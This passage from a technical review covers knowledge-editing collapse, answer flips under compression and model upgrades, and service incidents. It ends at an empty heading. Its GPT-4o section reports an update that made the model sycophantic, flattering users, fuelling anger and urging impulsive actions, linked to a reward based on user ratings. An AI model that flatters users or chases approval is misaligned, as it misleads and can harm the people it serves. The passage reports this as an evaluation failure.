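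If weak reasoning causes many of the failures on an edit's consequences, these failures should become rarer as models improve. Larger models do score better on RippleEdits. But recovery of old answers has not become rarer with model size in the models tested so far. MEMENTO's continuous prefix recovered the old answer for 79 percent of MEMIT's edits on GPT-2 XL and 84 percent on the larger Llama-3.

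## Experiments on general ability after one edit and after many

Some edits ruin the whole model rather than just disturbing a few neighbouring facts, and almost any general test shows the damage. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) call this loss of performance across many tasks model collapse. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, they used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After this one edit, the model could no longer write coherent text.

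### Perplexity as an alarm

Running a set of benchmarks after every edit takes too long, so Yang and colleagues looked for a faster way to detect a loss of ability. They chose perplexity on 50 or 1,000 English sentences drawn from books, Wikipedia and other web text. To check that perplexity tracks ability, they edited three models to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000, and ran benchmarks on all of them. Scores fell as perplexity rose, and they chose a perplexity of 1,000 as the warning threshold.

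They then tried four editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, starting each edit from the original model. The collapses they report came from ROME with CounterFact edits, with 77 on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama-2-7B. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,000. Its accuracy on PIQA, which offers two answers to each question about everyday physics, fell from 75.4 to 51.9 percent, close to chance. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, fell from 61.4 percent to zero.

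Fewer than 0.4 percent of the edits made GPT-J collapse, assuming Yang and colleagues tried every CounterFact record. That is too few to noticeably change an average over all edits, and they suspect that earlier studies overlooked collapse for this reason.

The usual locality test can also miss damage to a model's general ability. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of Apple's program Motion to Microsoft. The edit got a perfect locality score, but perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and accuracy on PIQA dropped from 70.8 to 54.6 percent. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto and scored zero on locality, while perplexity and PIQA accuracy hardly changed. A few locality prompts per edit are evidently too small a sample to show how an edit affects the whole model.

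### One-word subjects at the start of a prompt

ROME divides its weight change by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, so the change becomes enormous when this number is very small. Earlier work had linked such cases to single-token subjects at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 XL with KnowledgeDebugger, their graphical tool for trying out edits.

Editing the model to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica" raised its perplexity 50-fold. The denominator in the update formula and the size of the weight change were both three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. Two control edits did no such damage. In one, the subject "Sri Lanka" also opened the prompt but had more than one token. In the other, the subject "Germany" was a single token but came in the middle of the prompt, "The capital of Germany is".

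The damage spreads because a denominator that is too small inflates the shares $r(k)$. If the denominator is a thousand times too small and the rest of the formula stays the same, an unrelated key that would normally receive 0.001 of the change receives all of it, and a key with a share of 0.1 receives a hundred times the intended change. The edit then affects nearly every input instead of a small neighbourhood.

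Three hand-picked edits can't show how often the rule holds. The rule also doesn't describe the collapses of Llama-2-7B, which mostly involved names ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

### Damage below the alarm

Yang and colleagues next made 107 edits in a row, using either the CounterFact records that had caused a collapse or 107 ordinary ones. With the first set, nearly every method made every model collapse within 60 edits. GPT-2 XL did not collapse under MEMIT, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with benchmark scores in percent. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

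| Edits | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| 107 ordinary, ROME | 37.5 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 107 ordinary, MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| 107 ordinary, MEND | 44,600 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 107 hard, ROME | 119 billion | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After the ordinary MEMIT edits, the model had lost more than nine tenths of its score on Natural Questions, but its perplexity was 99.8, a tenth of the alarm threshold of 1,000. The alarm can therefore miss a badly damaged model, although it detects a ruined one. Comparing perplexity with the original model's would have been more sensitive here, since it had nearly tripled. The correlation used to justify the alarm comes from versions of the model ranging from intact to useless, so it is weak evidence about small changes, which can also cancel out in the average.

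### Scores as edits accumulate

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tracked gradual damage by applying edits one after another and running benchmarks along the way. They used seven editing methods and eleven models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and six Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning, school mathematics, reading comprehension and safety. The table gives Llama-2-7B's percentage accuracy on MMLU after CounterFact edits.

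| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | not reported | 0.0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

With ROME and MEMIT, the score stays stable at first and then drops steeply. Random guessing would get about 25 percent on this test, so a score near zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. After 100 ROME edits, the model answered a mathematics problem by repeating "4." over and over. After 10,000 edits, the models Li and colleagues tested produced empty or random output.

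The number of edits a model can take depends heavily on the combination of method and model. PMET left Llama-2-7B's scores almost unchanged through 1,000 edits, but it reduced Mistral-7B's to zero after 20 and GPT-2 XL's to zero after 50. Li and colleagues conclude that most methods are suitable for no more than a few dozen edits.

Li and colleagues' results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who also edited Llama-2-7B with CounterFact. About 100 ROME edits ruined the model in Li and colleagues' study but left it nearly intact in Yang and colleagues', while MEND showed the opposite pattern. Hard cases are unlikely to explain the difference for ROME, since only 21 single edits had ruined this model. Different settings are a more plausible explanation. MEND's flat scores in Li and colleagues' study could also mean that its edits hardly took effect, which can't be ruled out because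 they don't report edit success.

They also report that larger models lose less general ability after editing. This held for ROME on the Pythia models, but the effect of MEMIT didn't depend on size. Before any edit, the Pythia models scored close to chance on MMLU and solved only a few percent of the mathematics problems, so their scores had little room to fall. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about much larger models.

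Scores on the safety benchmarks generally worsened after dozens of edits, but many improved again after 100. Li and colleagues suspect that these multiple-choice scores improved because the edits had severely damaged the models.

### Where long sequences stand in 2026

Newer methods can make many more edits before general ability declines. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* repeated AlphaEdit's original tests and extended them to 10,000 edits. General ability was stable through 3,000 edits and declined on some models after about 5,000. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Llama-3-8B also became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL did not collapse on the general tests.

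Some of these results need checking. After 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer on only 48 to 50 percent of the edited prompts, about what chance would give on a test that compares two answers. GPT-J was back at 97.8 percent after 10,000 edits. A model that had lost its edits would not normally recover them, and the study does not establish whether the rebound is an artefact. Incoherent text also appeared after editing, and the study could not determine whether the edits or the code caused it.

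Studies disagree on when AlphaEdit fails. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with AlphaEdit, MEMIT and two related methods typically fell to near zero on general language tasks within 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided this collapse through 20,877 edits. The subject of the edits may matter too. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical edits, AlphaEdit preserved most general ability after 100 successive edits, but Llama models edited with MEMIT dropped to zero on factual questions and school mathematics. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found substantial losses in mathematics, sentiment analysis and logical inference even when MEMIT or AlphaEdit inserted thousands of facts at once rather than one after another.

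*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the damage to the dominant singular directions of a weight matrix, which are the input and output patterns the matrix amplifies most. General ability depends on these directions, and repeated updates gradually distort them. Since ROME and MEMIT best protect the directions that most inputs use, benchmark scores could hold steady until the accumulated updates reach those directions.

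The experiments with the longest sequences of edits use what Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the method computes the gradient at the edited layer's output, which indicates how that output should change. It subtracts the running average of these gradients over all edits so far and divides by their running standard deviation. A regression with a penalty on large weights then turns the result into a weight change. Subtracting the average removes what the gradients have in common, so later updates are less likely to reinforce earlier ones.

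The total change to the weights after many edits depends heavily on the directions of the individual changes. Suppose 30,000 edits arrive in 300 batches and each batch changes the weights by the same amount $u$. The total change is $300u$ if all the changes point the same way, but only $\sqrt{300}\,u \approx 17u$ if they are all at right angles to one another. Ma and colleagues found that the changes from successive batches were close to right angles in GPT-J.

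Three methods that use this normalisation, including the paper's own StableEdit, largely kept Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, through 30,000 edits. Scores for other methods fell rapidly. After 500,000 edits on the same model, StableEdit had an edit success of 72.4 percent.

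The best methods are therefore no longer limited to a few dozen edits. But five language tasks are a lenient test of general ability, since *Moir* found that mathematics and coding fail much sooner than general language performance. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) tested mathematics and coding too, and reports that its method preserved them better over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B than MEMIT, ROME or fine-tuning did. In both studies, the developers tested their own method.

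Scores can also stay stable because the editing method barely changes the model, as apparently happened in one of Ma and colleagues' tests. When they removed the normalisation from StableEdit, edit success on Mistral-7B fell from 78.9 to 39.1 percent, which they describe as a collapse. However, the unedited model had also scored 39.1 percent, and three other scores were within 0.03 points of its results.

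### Image classifiers under worse conditions

A model can also lose ability on kinds of input that the standard test leaves out. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) edited image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a category such as "car". In one task, the edit was meant to help a classifier recognise vehicles on snow, and the training pictures were ordinary photographs with the road replaced by a snow texture.

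They then measured robustness, meaning how well a model copes with altered inputs, on pictures with blur, weather effects and other corruptions. Their penalty for an edit is the change in accuracy on corrupted pictures from the original task:

$$\text{Penalty} = A_{\text{edited}}(\text{corrupted}) - A_{\text{original}}(\text{corrupted})$$

Edited models generally did worse on the corrupted pictures. A method that makes a small, structured change to one layer did less damage than fine-tuning that layer.

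These results don't show that ordinary accuracy stayed the same. On clean pictures from the original task, accuracy generally fell as performance on the edited task rose, so the penalty includes damage that a standard test would also reveal. To isolate the hidden part, one would have to subtract the loss on clean pictures:

$$\text{Hidden loss} = \text{Penalty} - \big[A_{\text{edited}}(\text{clean}) - A_{\text{original}}(\text{clean})\big]$$

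A value below zero would mean that editing hurt performance on corrupted pictures more than on clean ones.

Better evidence comes from their experiments with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. They adapted it to handwritten digits and house numbers, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by changing a single layer. Fine-tuning the whole model gave the better combination of accuracy on clean pictures and on the new task. But with the weights close to their fully edited values, changing certain single layers left the model more accurate on corrupted pictures, so a developer who compared only clean-picture and new-task accuracy could have chosen the less robust model.

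### Flat benchmarks after an edit

Most single edits barely change a model's benchmark scores. After Li and colleagues made one ROME edit to Llama-2-7B, accuracy went from 45.87 to 45.81 percent on MMLU, from 40.00 to 39.91 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and from 59.21 to 59.30 percent on common-sense questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 14.40 to 15.31 percent.

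None of these scores would worry a developer, but the last one reflects a good deal of change in individual answers. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the model went from 190 right answers to 202 after an edit to a single fact. At least 12 answers must have gone from wrong to right, and more if others went from right to wrong. Random variation in word choice is an unlikely cause, because several edited versions repeated the original model's solution to a sample problem word for word.

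After 50 MEMIT edits, the model got that sample problem wrong, although its accuracy on GSM8K as a whole rose slightly, from 14.40 to 15.09 percent. In the problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30 percent fewer in its third than in its second. The unedited model correctly gave a total of 366. The edited model gave 306, in fluent prose and with a plausible calculation.

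Benchmark results can also stay about the same after many edits. The 107 ordinary ROME edits changed Llama-2-7B's perplexity by less than 1 percent. The benchmark average also held steady through the 3,000 fine-tuning edits by Jeong and colleagues, even though locality nearly halved.

How much a normal benchmark score should reassure someone depends on the kind of change they fear. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model has undergone a given change are multiplied by

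$$\frac{P(\text{normal score} \mid \text{changed})}{P(\text{normal score} \mid \text{unchanged})}$$

A normal score is strong evidence against broad damage to a model but almost no evidence against a narrow change. Suppose that 95 of 100 unchanged models get a normal score, compared with 94 of 100 models with one altered fact and 1 of 100 collapsed models. A normal score then divides the odds that a model has collapsed rather than stayed unchanged by 95. It lowers the odds that the model has one altered fact by only about 1 percent.

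## Item-by-item comparisons of model versions and reports of incidents

Besides editing trained models, developers compress them to make them cheaper to run, replace them with new versions and alter the software around them. In each case, they can ask the system the same questions before and after the change. Researchers who compared the answers one by one found that, as in the editing experiments, many answers changed while the average score hardly moved.

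### Compressed models

Dutta and colleagues published an early comparison of this kind in 2024. They compressed five chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights and tested each copy against its original on seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original's, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers flipped between right and wrong. The table gives some of their MMLU results. GPTQ, SmoothQuant, AWQ and bitsandbytes are quantisation methods.

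| Model and compression | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GPTQ 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, SmoothQuant 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, AWQ 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.50 |
| Llama-2-13B, AWQ 4-bit | −0.15 | 6.36 |
| Llama-2-70B, AWQ 4-bit | −0.76 | 4.05 |
| Yi-34B, bitsandbytes 8-bit | +0.05 | 2.51 |

The highest flip rate came with an accuracy loss of 2.36 points, which a careful developer might have noticed. The change in Llama-2-13B was harder to notice, because its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points while one answer in sixteen flipped. But the 8-bit version of GPTQ, which compresses only the weights, changed almost no answers.

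The clearest case comes from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics in which a model has to write out its solutions. Cohere's Command R+ solved 917 of the 1,319 problems both before and after 8-bit compression. But the results changed on 12.4 percent of the problems, with 82 going from solved to failed and 82 from failed to solved.

Gains and losses can balance like this because a model's top choice usually leads the runner-up by less when it is wrong, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. Yi-34B got about three quarters of the MMLU questions right, and 8-bit compression changed 1.6 percent of its right answers and 7.8 percent of its wrong ones. The published rates imply that about two thirds of the changed wrong answers became right, twice the share expected from a random choice among the other three options, so the correct option was evidently often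 the runner-up. As a result, 1.2 percent of all questions went from right to wrong and 1.3 percent went from wrong to right.

Margins also explain why fewer answers flip on easy tests. Compression to 4 bits with bitsandbytes flipped 5.7 to 10.9 percent of answers on MMLU, but only 3.8 to 6.7 percent on PIQA, where the models score higher. Larger models' answers also flipped less often. On MMLU, the three 4-bit methods flipped 7.5 to 10.7 percent of Llama-2-7B's answers and 4.1 to 5.7 percent of Llama-2-70B's.

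It is less certain that flips make a model worse to use. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards. But Llama-2-13B's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 after SmoothQuant, although 8.7 percent of its MMLU answers had flipped. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the grading, and they treat flips as a warning that behaviour has changed in ways that may or may not matter for a given use.

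### From shifted probabilities to flipped answers

Later work has looked for a rule that connects flips to the movement of the probabilities beneath them. One candidate is total variation, which is half the sum of all changes in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

If a model's probabilities for two tokens change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.2. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that Almeida Felicio studied 802 compressed copies of 19 language models and found that the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. So when the average total variation was 0.03, the top token changed at about 3 percent of positions.

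Nothing in the mathematics requires so neat a ratio. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on the flip rate from the original model's margins. If the share of positions with a margin below $h$ is at most $\rho h$ for small $h$, then

$$\text{flip rate} \le 2\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{TV}}$$

With $\rho = 1$ and an average total variation of 0.02, up to 40 percent of the top tokens could change, twenty times as many as expected from the ratio. Compression changes far fewer than this limit because it spreads its disturbance widely instead of concentrating it on near-ties. Random noise with no preferred direction reproduces the observed ratio to within 4 percent.

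An edit has a preferred direction, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio after an edit. The type of change also mattered in *Sirius-Tiamat*'s tests of a small decision model, where total variation was a useful guide to flips when the weights were rounded but a poor one for deletion.

Even a count of the answers that flip between model versions misses some of the change. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied 4-bit compression in models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. Accuracy barely moved, and only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped. But compression could still shift the underlying scores toward those the model gives when average values replace the picture's content. Such a shift would push the model toward ignoring the picture, a fault that neither accuracy nor a count of flips would identify.

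### New versions of small open models

Unlike compression, which is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, a new version is meant to improve it, so some changed answers are intended. The interesting cases are the items on which the new version does worse even though its average performance improves.

Answers that change between versions are hard to count when a model chooses its words at random, because the same version may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each question ten times, using 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. The study compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B.

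To separate real changes from luck, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved. For each item, it divides the change in the share of right answers by the change that measurement error typically produces:

$$\mathrm{RCI}_i = \frac{p_{\text{new},i} - p_{\text{old},i}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

An item counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. By this standard, 21.3 percent of the items changed between the Llama versions and 28.0 percent between the Qwen versions. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points, respectively.

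The subjects in which a new version got worse differed between the families. Llama-3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but declined in physics, while Qwen3 improved in economics, psychology and physics but declined in law. A law firm that moved to Qwen3 because of its higher average could have got a model that performed worse in law.

The index is lenient on some items because Cacioli uses one value of $S_{\text{diff}}$ per pair of models, 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen. With these values, two more or two fewer right answers out of ten count as a reliable change. For a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone produces a typical difference of 0.22 between two sets of ten runs. The values are low because more than half of the items were always right or always wrong in both versions and so showed no variation. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification but reports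 that even more changes counted as reliable with separate values for each level of difficulty.

To check the results against chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent changes after each shuffle. In the Qwen pair, 306 items got reliably better and 254 got reliably worse. In 95 percent of the shuffles, there were no more than 299 apparent changes in either direction, so only the gains exceeded the chance level.

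This doesn't mean that Qwen's losses were noise. Cacioli describes the shuffles as "block-level", which suggests that each one swapped an item's two full sets of ten answers. Such a swap can turn a gain into a loss but can't make a changed item look unchanged, so all 560 changed items would remain. They would be split at random into about 280 gains and 280 losses, and the 95th percentile would be close to the published 299. The test would then check whether gains outnumber losses without checking whether either is real.

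The size of the changes is better evidence. Of the 560 items, 472 (84.3 percent) changed by at least four answers out of ten. Even if all 306 gains were that large, at least 166 items must have had losses of that size. If nothing had really changed, chance would have produced at most about 38 such losses among the 652 items that were not always right or always wrong in both versions. Most of Qwen's large losses are therefore probably genuine.

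The published counts for Llama conflict. A share of 21.3 percent means 426 changed items, but the reported 321 gains and 270 losses add up to 591, or nearly 30 percent. On the smaller count, about 301 items changed by at least four answers out of ten, and chance would explain at most 110. The Llama versions evidently differ on many items, but the 21 percent figure is uncertain.

Cacioli also checked what an ordinary test would have found. In this test, the two Llama versions answered each question once, always choosing the most likely token, with no random sampling. The single run missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed items it covered, or 42 percent. It also flagged 329 items as changed, 83 of which had not changed reliably. These false alarms made up 25 percent of the flagged items and about 5 percent of the items without a reliable change. *Beyond the Mean* incorrectly gives the 25 percent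 as the share of unchanged items that were falsely flagged.

### Three versions of a commercial model

Cacioli's models have 7 or 8 billion weights. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) extended the method to three commercial OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 900 items 50 times each. The items came from three benchmarks: SuperGPQA, which tests graduate-level knowledge; Omni-MATH hard, which tests olympiad mathematics; and IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions in ways a program can check.

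| Change of version | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better (%) | Reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
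| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 |

In all nine comparisons, some items improved and others declined. The average rose in six of them, yet in each of those six between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of the items got reliably worse. Where the average fell, up to 10.7 percent of the items got reliably better. A company that approved every upgrade with a higher average would have accepted all six upgrades despite the declines.

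Xu and Wu's standard for a reliable change is stricter than Cacioli's. The share of right answers has to change by at least 20 percentage points, and the change has to pass Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often randomly dividing the same right and wrong answers between the two models would produce a difference at least as large. Suppose an item goes from 50 right answers in 50 runs to 40. All ten failures would fall on one model by chance only about once in 840 cases, so this is strong evidence of a change. A move from 30 right answers in 50 runs to 20 is also 20 points, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 14 cases, so it doesn't count. A further correction allows for the large number of items tested.

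They then ran a permutation test on the whole procedure. For each item, they pooled the 100 outcomes from the two models, randomly assigned 50 to each model, and repeated the classification. Unlike swapping whole sets, this mixes the two models' answers, so it shows how many changes chance would produce. In 1,000 repetitions, the procedure flagged no item as reliably changed.

This result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the correction for multiple tests limits the chance of flagging any item to 5 percent when nothing has changed. When some items have changed, the correction limits false alarms to an average of 5 percent of the flagged items. Up to about 23 of the 457 changes flagged as reliable in the nine comparisons could therefore be spurious, which would not change the overall findings.

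Single runs were also a poor way to detect changes here. Xu and Wu randomly drew one of the 50 answers for each item from each model. On 232 of the 457 items with a reliable change, the two answers showed no flip, and on another 18 the flip was in the wrong direction. There were also flips on 171 items without a reliable change, so only about half of all flips matched a reliable change in the same direction.

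GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on IFBench depends partly on how strictly the replies are scored. The benchmark's official strict scoring checks each reply exactly as the model wrote it, while its official loose scoring checks the reply again after a program has removed some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. The newer model followed the instructions about as often as before but formatted its replies in a way that the strict checker rejected. A company whose software reads the replies would see the full decline, but a person reading them might not notice it. Because Xu and Wu publish the shares of changed items only for strict scoring, some of the 13.3 percent that got worse may have changed only in format.

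Averages for subsets of a benchmark show some of this movement without repeated runs. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on SuperGPQA rose by an average of 3.8 points, but it rose by 8.4 points on questions labelled easy and by only 0.1 on those labelled hard.

### How far the shares apply to ordinary use

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models neither always succeed nor always fail. They tested eleven candidates with 30 items each and counted the items on which at least one model was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time. Omni-MATH hard had 21 such items, IFBench 17 and SuperGPQA 13. MMLU-Pro, which Cacioli had used for the smaller models, had only 2.

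This choice makes changes easier to detect, but also more common than they would be on easier questions. An upgrade that changes 20 percent of the items on IFBench would probably change far fewer answers to the simple requests in any real workload. Xu and Wu say that their shares are not rates for arbitrary uses. An individual customer can't infer much from the shares either, since a customer with unusual and difficult requests may be closer to the benchmark than to the average user.

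The set-up also leaves some doubt about what caused the differences between versions. Xu and Wu kept every request setting the same and replaced only the model's name, as a customer would, but the same setting can have different effects in different versions. At "medium" reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 7,653 tokens per mathematics problem and GPT-5.5 wrote 3,705. The models also ran one after the other between 30 July and 13 August 2026, so a temporary fault in OpenAI's service could have affected one version and not the next. A difference between two commercial versions can therefore come from the weights, the length of the reasoning or the software that runs the model, which matters little to a customer checking whether an upgrade is safe but does matter for the comparison with model editing.

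The choice of prompt also affects the losses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of several models on judging how relevant a document is to a search query. In nearly all model families, the newer version lost more of the older one's correct judgements with the established prompt EXAM than with another established prompt, UMBRELA. Moving back to an older version could lose even more correct judgements than the upgrade had, as expected when the newer version is better and so has more correct judgements to lose.

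### Predicting which answers will get worse

Repeated runs on hundreds of items are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which correct answers an update is likely to make wrong. When a model is compressed, the original model's margin is a good indicator. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a similar indicator for new versions. They studied six updates of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

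Their measure of success is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen item that got worse above a randomly chosen item that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

In the five updates between models of comparable strength, the old model's low confidence predicted losses on MMLU-Pro with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. This agrees with the role of margins under compression. In programming, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.70, so the old model's confidence was sometimes worse than chance at predicting losses. One wrong line can make a program fail, and the average confidence over all the program's tokens may hardly reflect that line.

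Signals that compare the two versions did better on some of these tasks. One is likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one. It often improved predictions for programming and harder mathematics, but whether and how much it helped depended on the update. Combining several such signals rarely improved on the best single one. Sheng and Lu conclude that no signal works for all tasks and updates.

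The best results also depend on knowing which questions the old version answered correctly, and a user doesn't have that information. When Sheng and Lu considered only those questions in MMLU-Pro, the new version's low confidence predicted losses with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. Over all questions, this dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new answer may be wrong, but without an answer key a user can't tell from it whether the old answer was better.

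In a practical trial, Sheng and Lu sent the 10 percent of questions with the highest predicted risk back to the old version. Accuracy clearly improved in only one case, an update of Gemma tested on programming problems, where it rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other cases, the system lost roughly as many correct answers from the new version as it recovered from the old one. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse.

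The signals' failure may be partly due to how losses are defined. Sheng and Lu identify a loss from a single run of each version, choosing the most likely token at every step. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, a quarter of the flips in such runs occurred on items without a reliable change, and a signal can hardly predict flips that are nearly accidental. The programming benchmarks were also small, and one had only 10 to 17 losses per update. A larger study with repeated runs might find better signals, but nobody can yet list the vulnerable items before testing them.

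### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

In these experiments, researchers knew that the model had changed and looked for differences. Companies have also reported changes that went unnoticed until users complained.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, on 27 April and began to restore the earlier version of the model the next day.

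The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

OpenAI failed to catch the sycophancy before release because none of the required evaluations measured it, although the company had researchers working on related problems. Dilution is an unlikely explanation, because the change affected the model's general manner and became clear within days of ordinary use. Noise doesn't explain the failure either, since the user trial gave a clear signal in the wrong direction. People often like to be agreed with, so approval ratings can rise as flattery increases. The training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based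 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The GPT-4o case differs from the flips in MMLU answers because the change was broad. A good average on other qualities did not reveal the change in sycophancy, but a single average for sycophancy might have.

### Three faults in the service behind Claude

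A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for one of them.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

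Such a fault is hard to see in an average mainly because unaffected requests dilute it. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, an average over all traffic would have dropped by only 0.8 points in the early weeks. The effect was much larger for some users, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server was likely to return to it. The share of misrouted requests peaked at only 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's, so customers of different services had good reason to disagree about whether anything was wrong. A missing test also contributed, and Anthropic has since planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, where such a routing error can show up.

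Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests this affected. It later added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, so the lack of one was at least part of the cause.

The remaining fault was the hardest to reproduce. Anthropic's software chose the next token using a fast approximate search for the most likely candidates. A bug in the compiler, which translates the software into machine instructions, sometimes made the search omit the most likely token. The error depended on how many requests the system processed together and even on whether debugging tools were running, so a prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug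 since December 2024. Engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

Noise was the main obstacle here. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first complaints, in early August, also looked like the usual variation in feedback. Privacy rules that restrict engineers' access to conversations slowed the investigation further.

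### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

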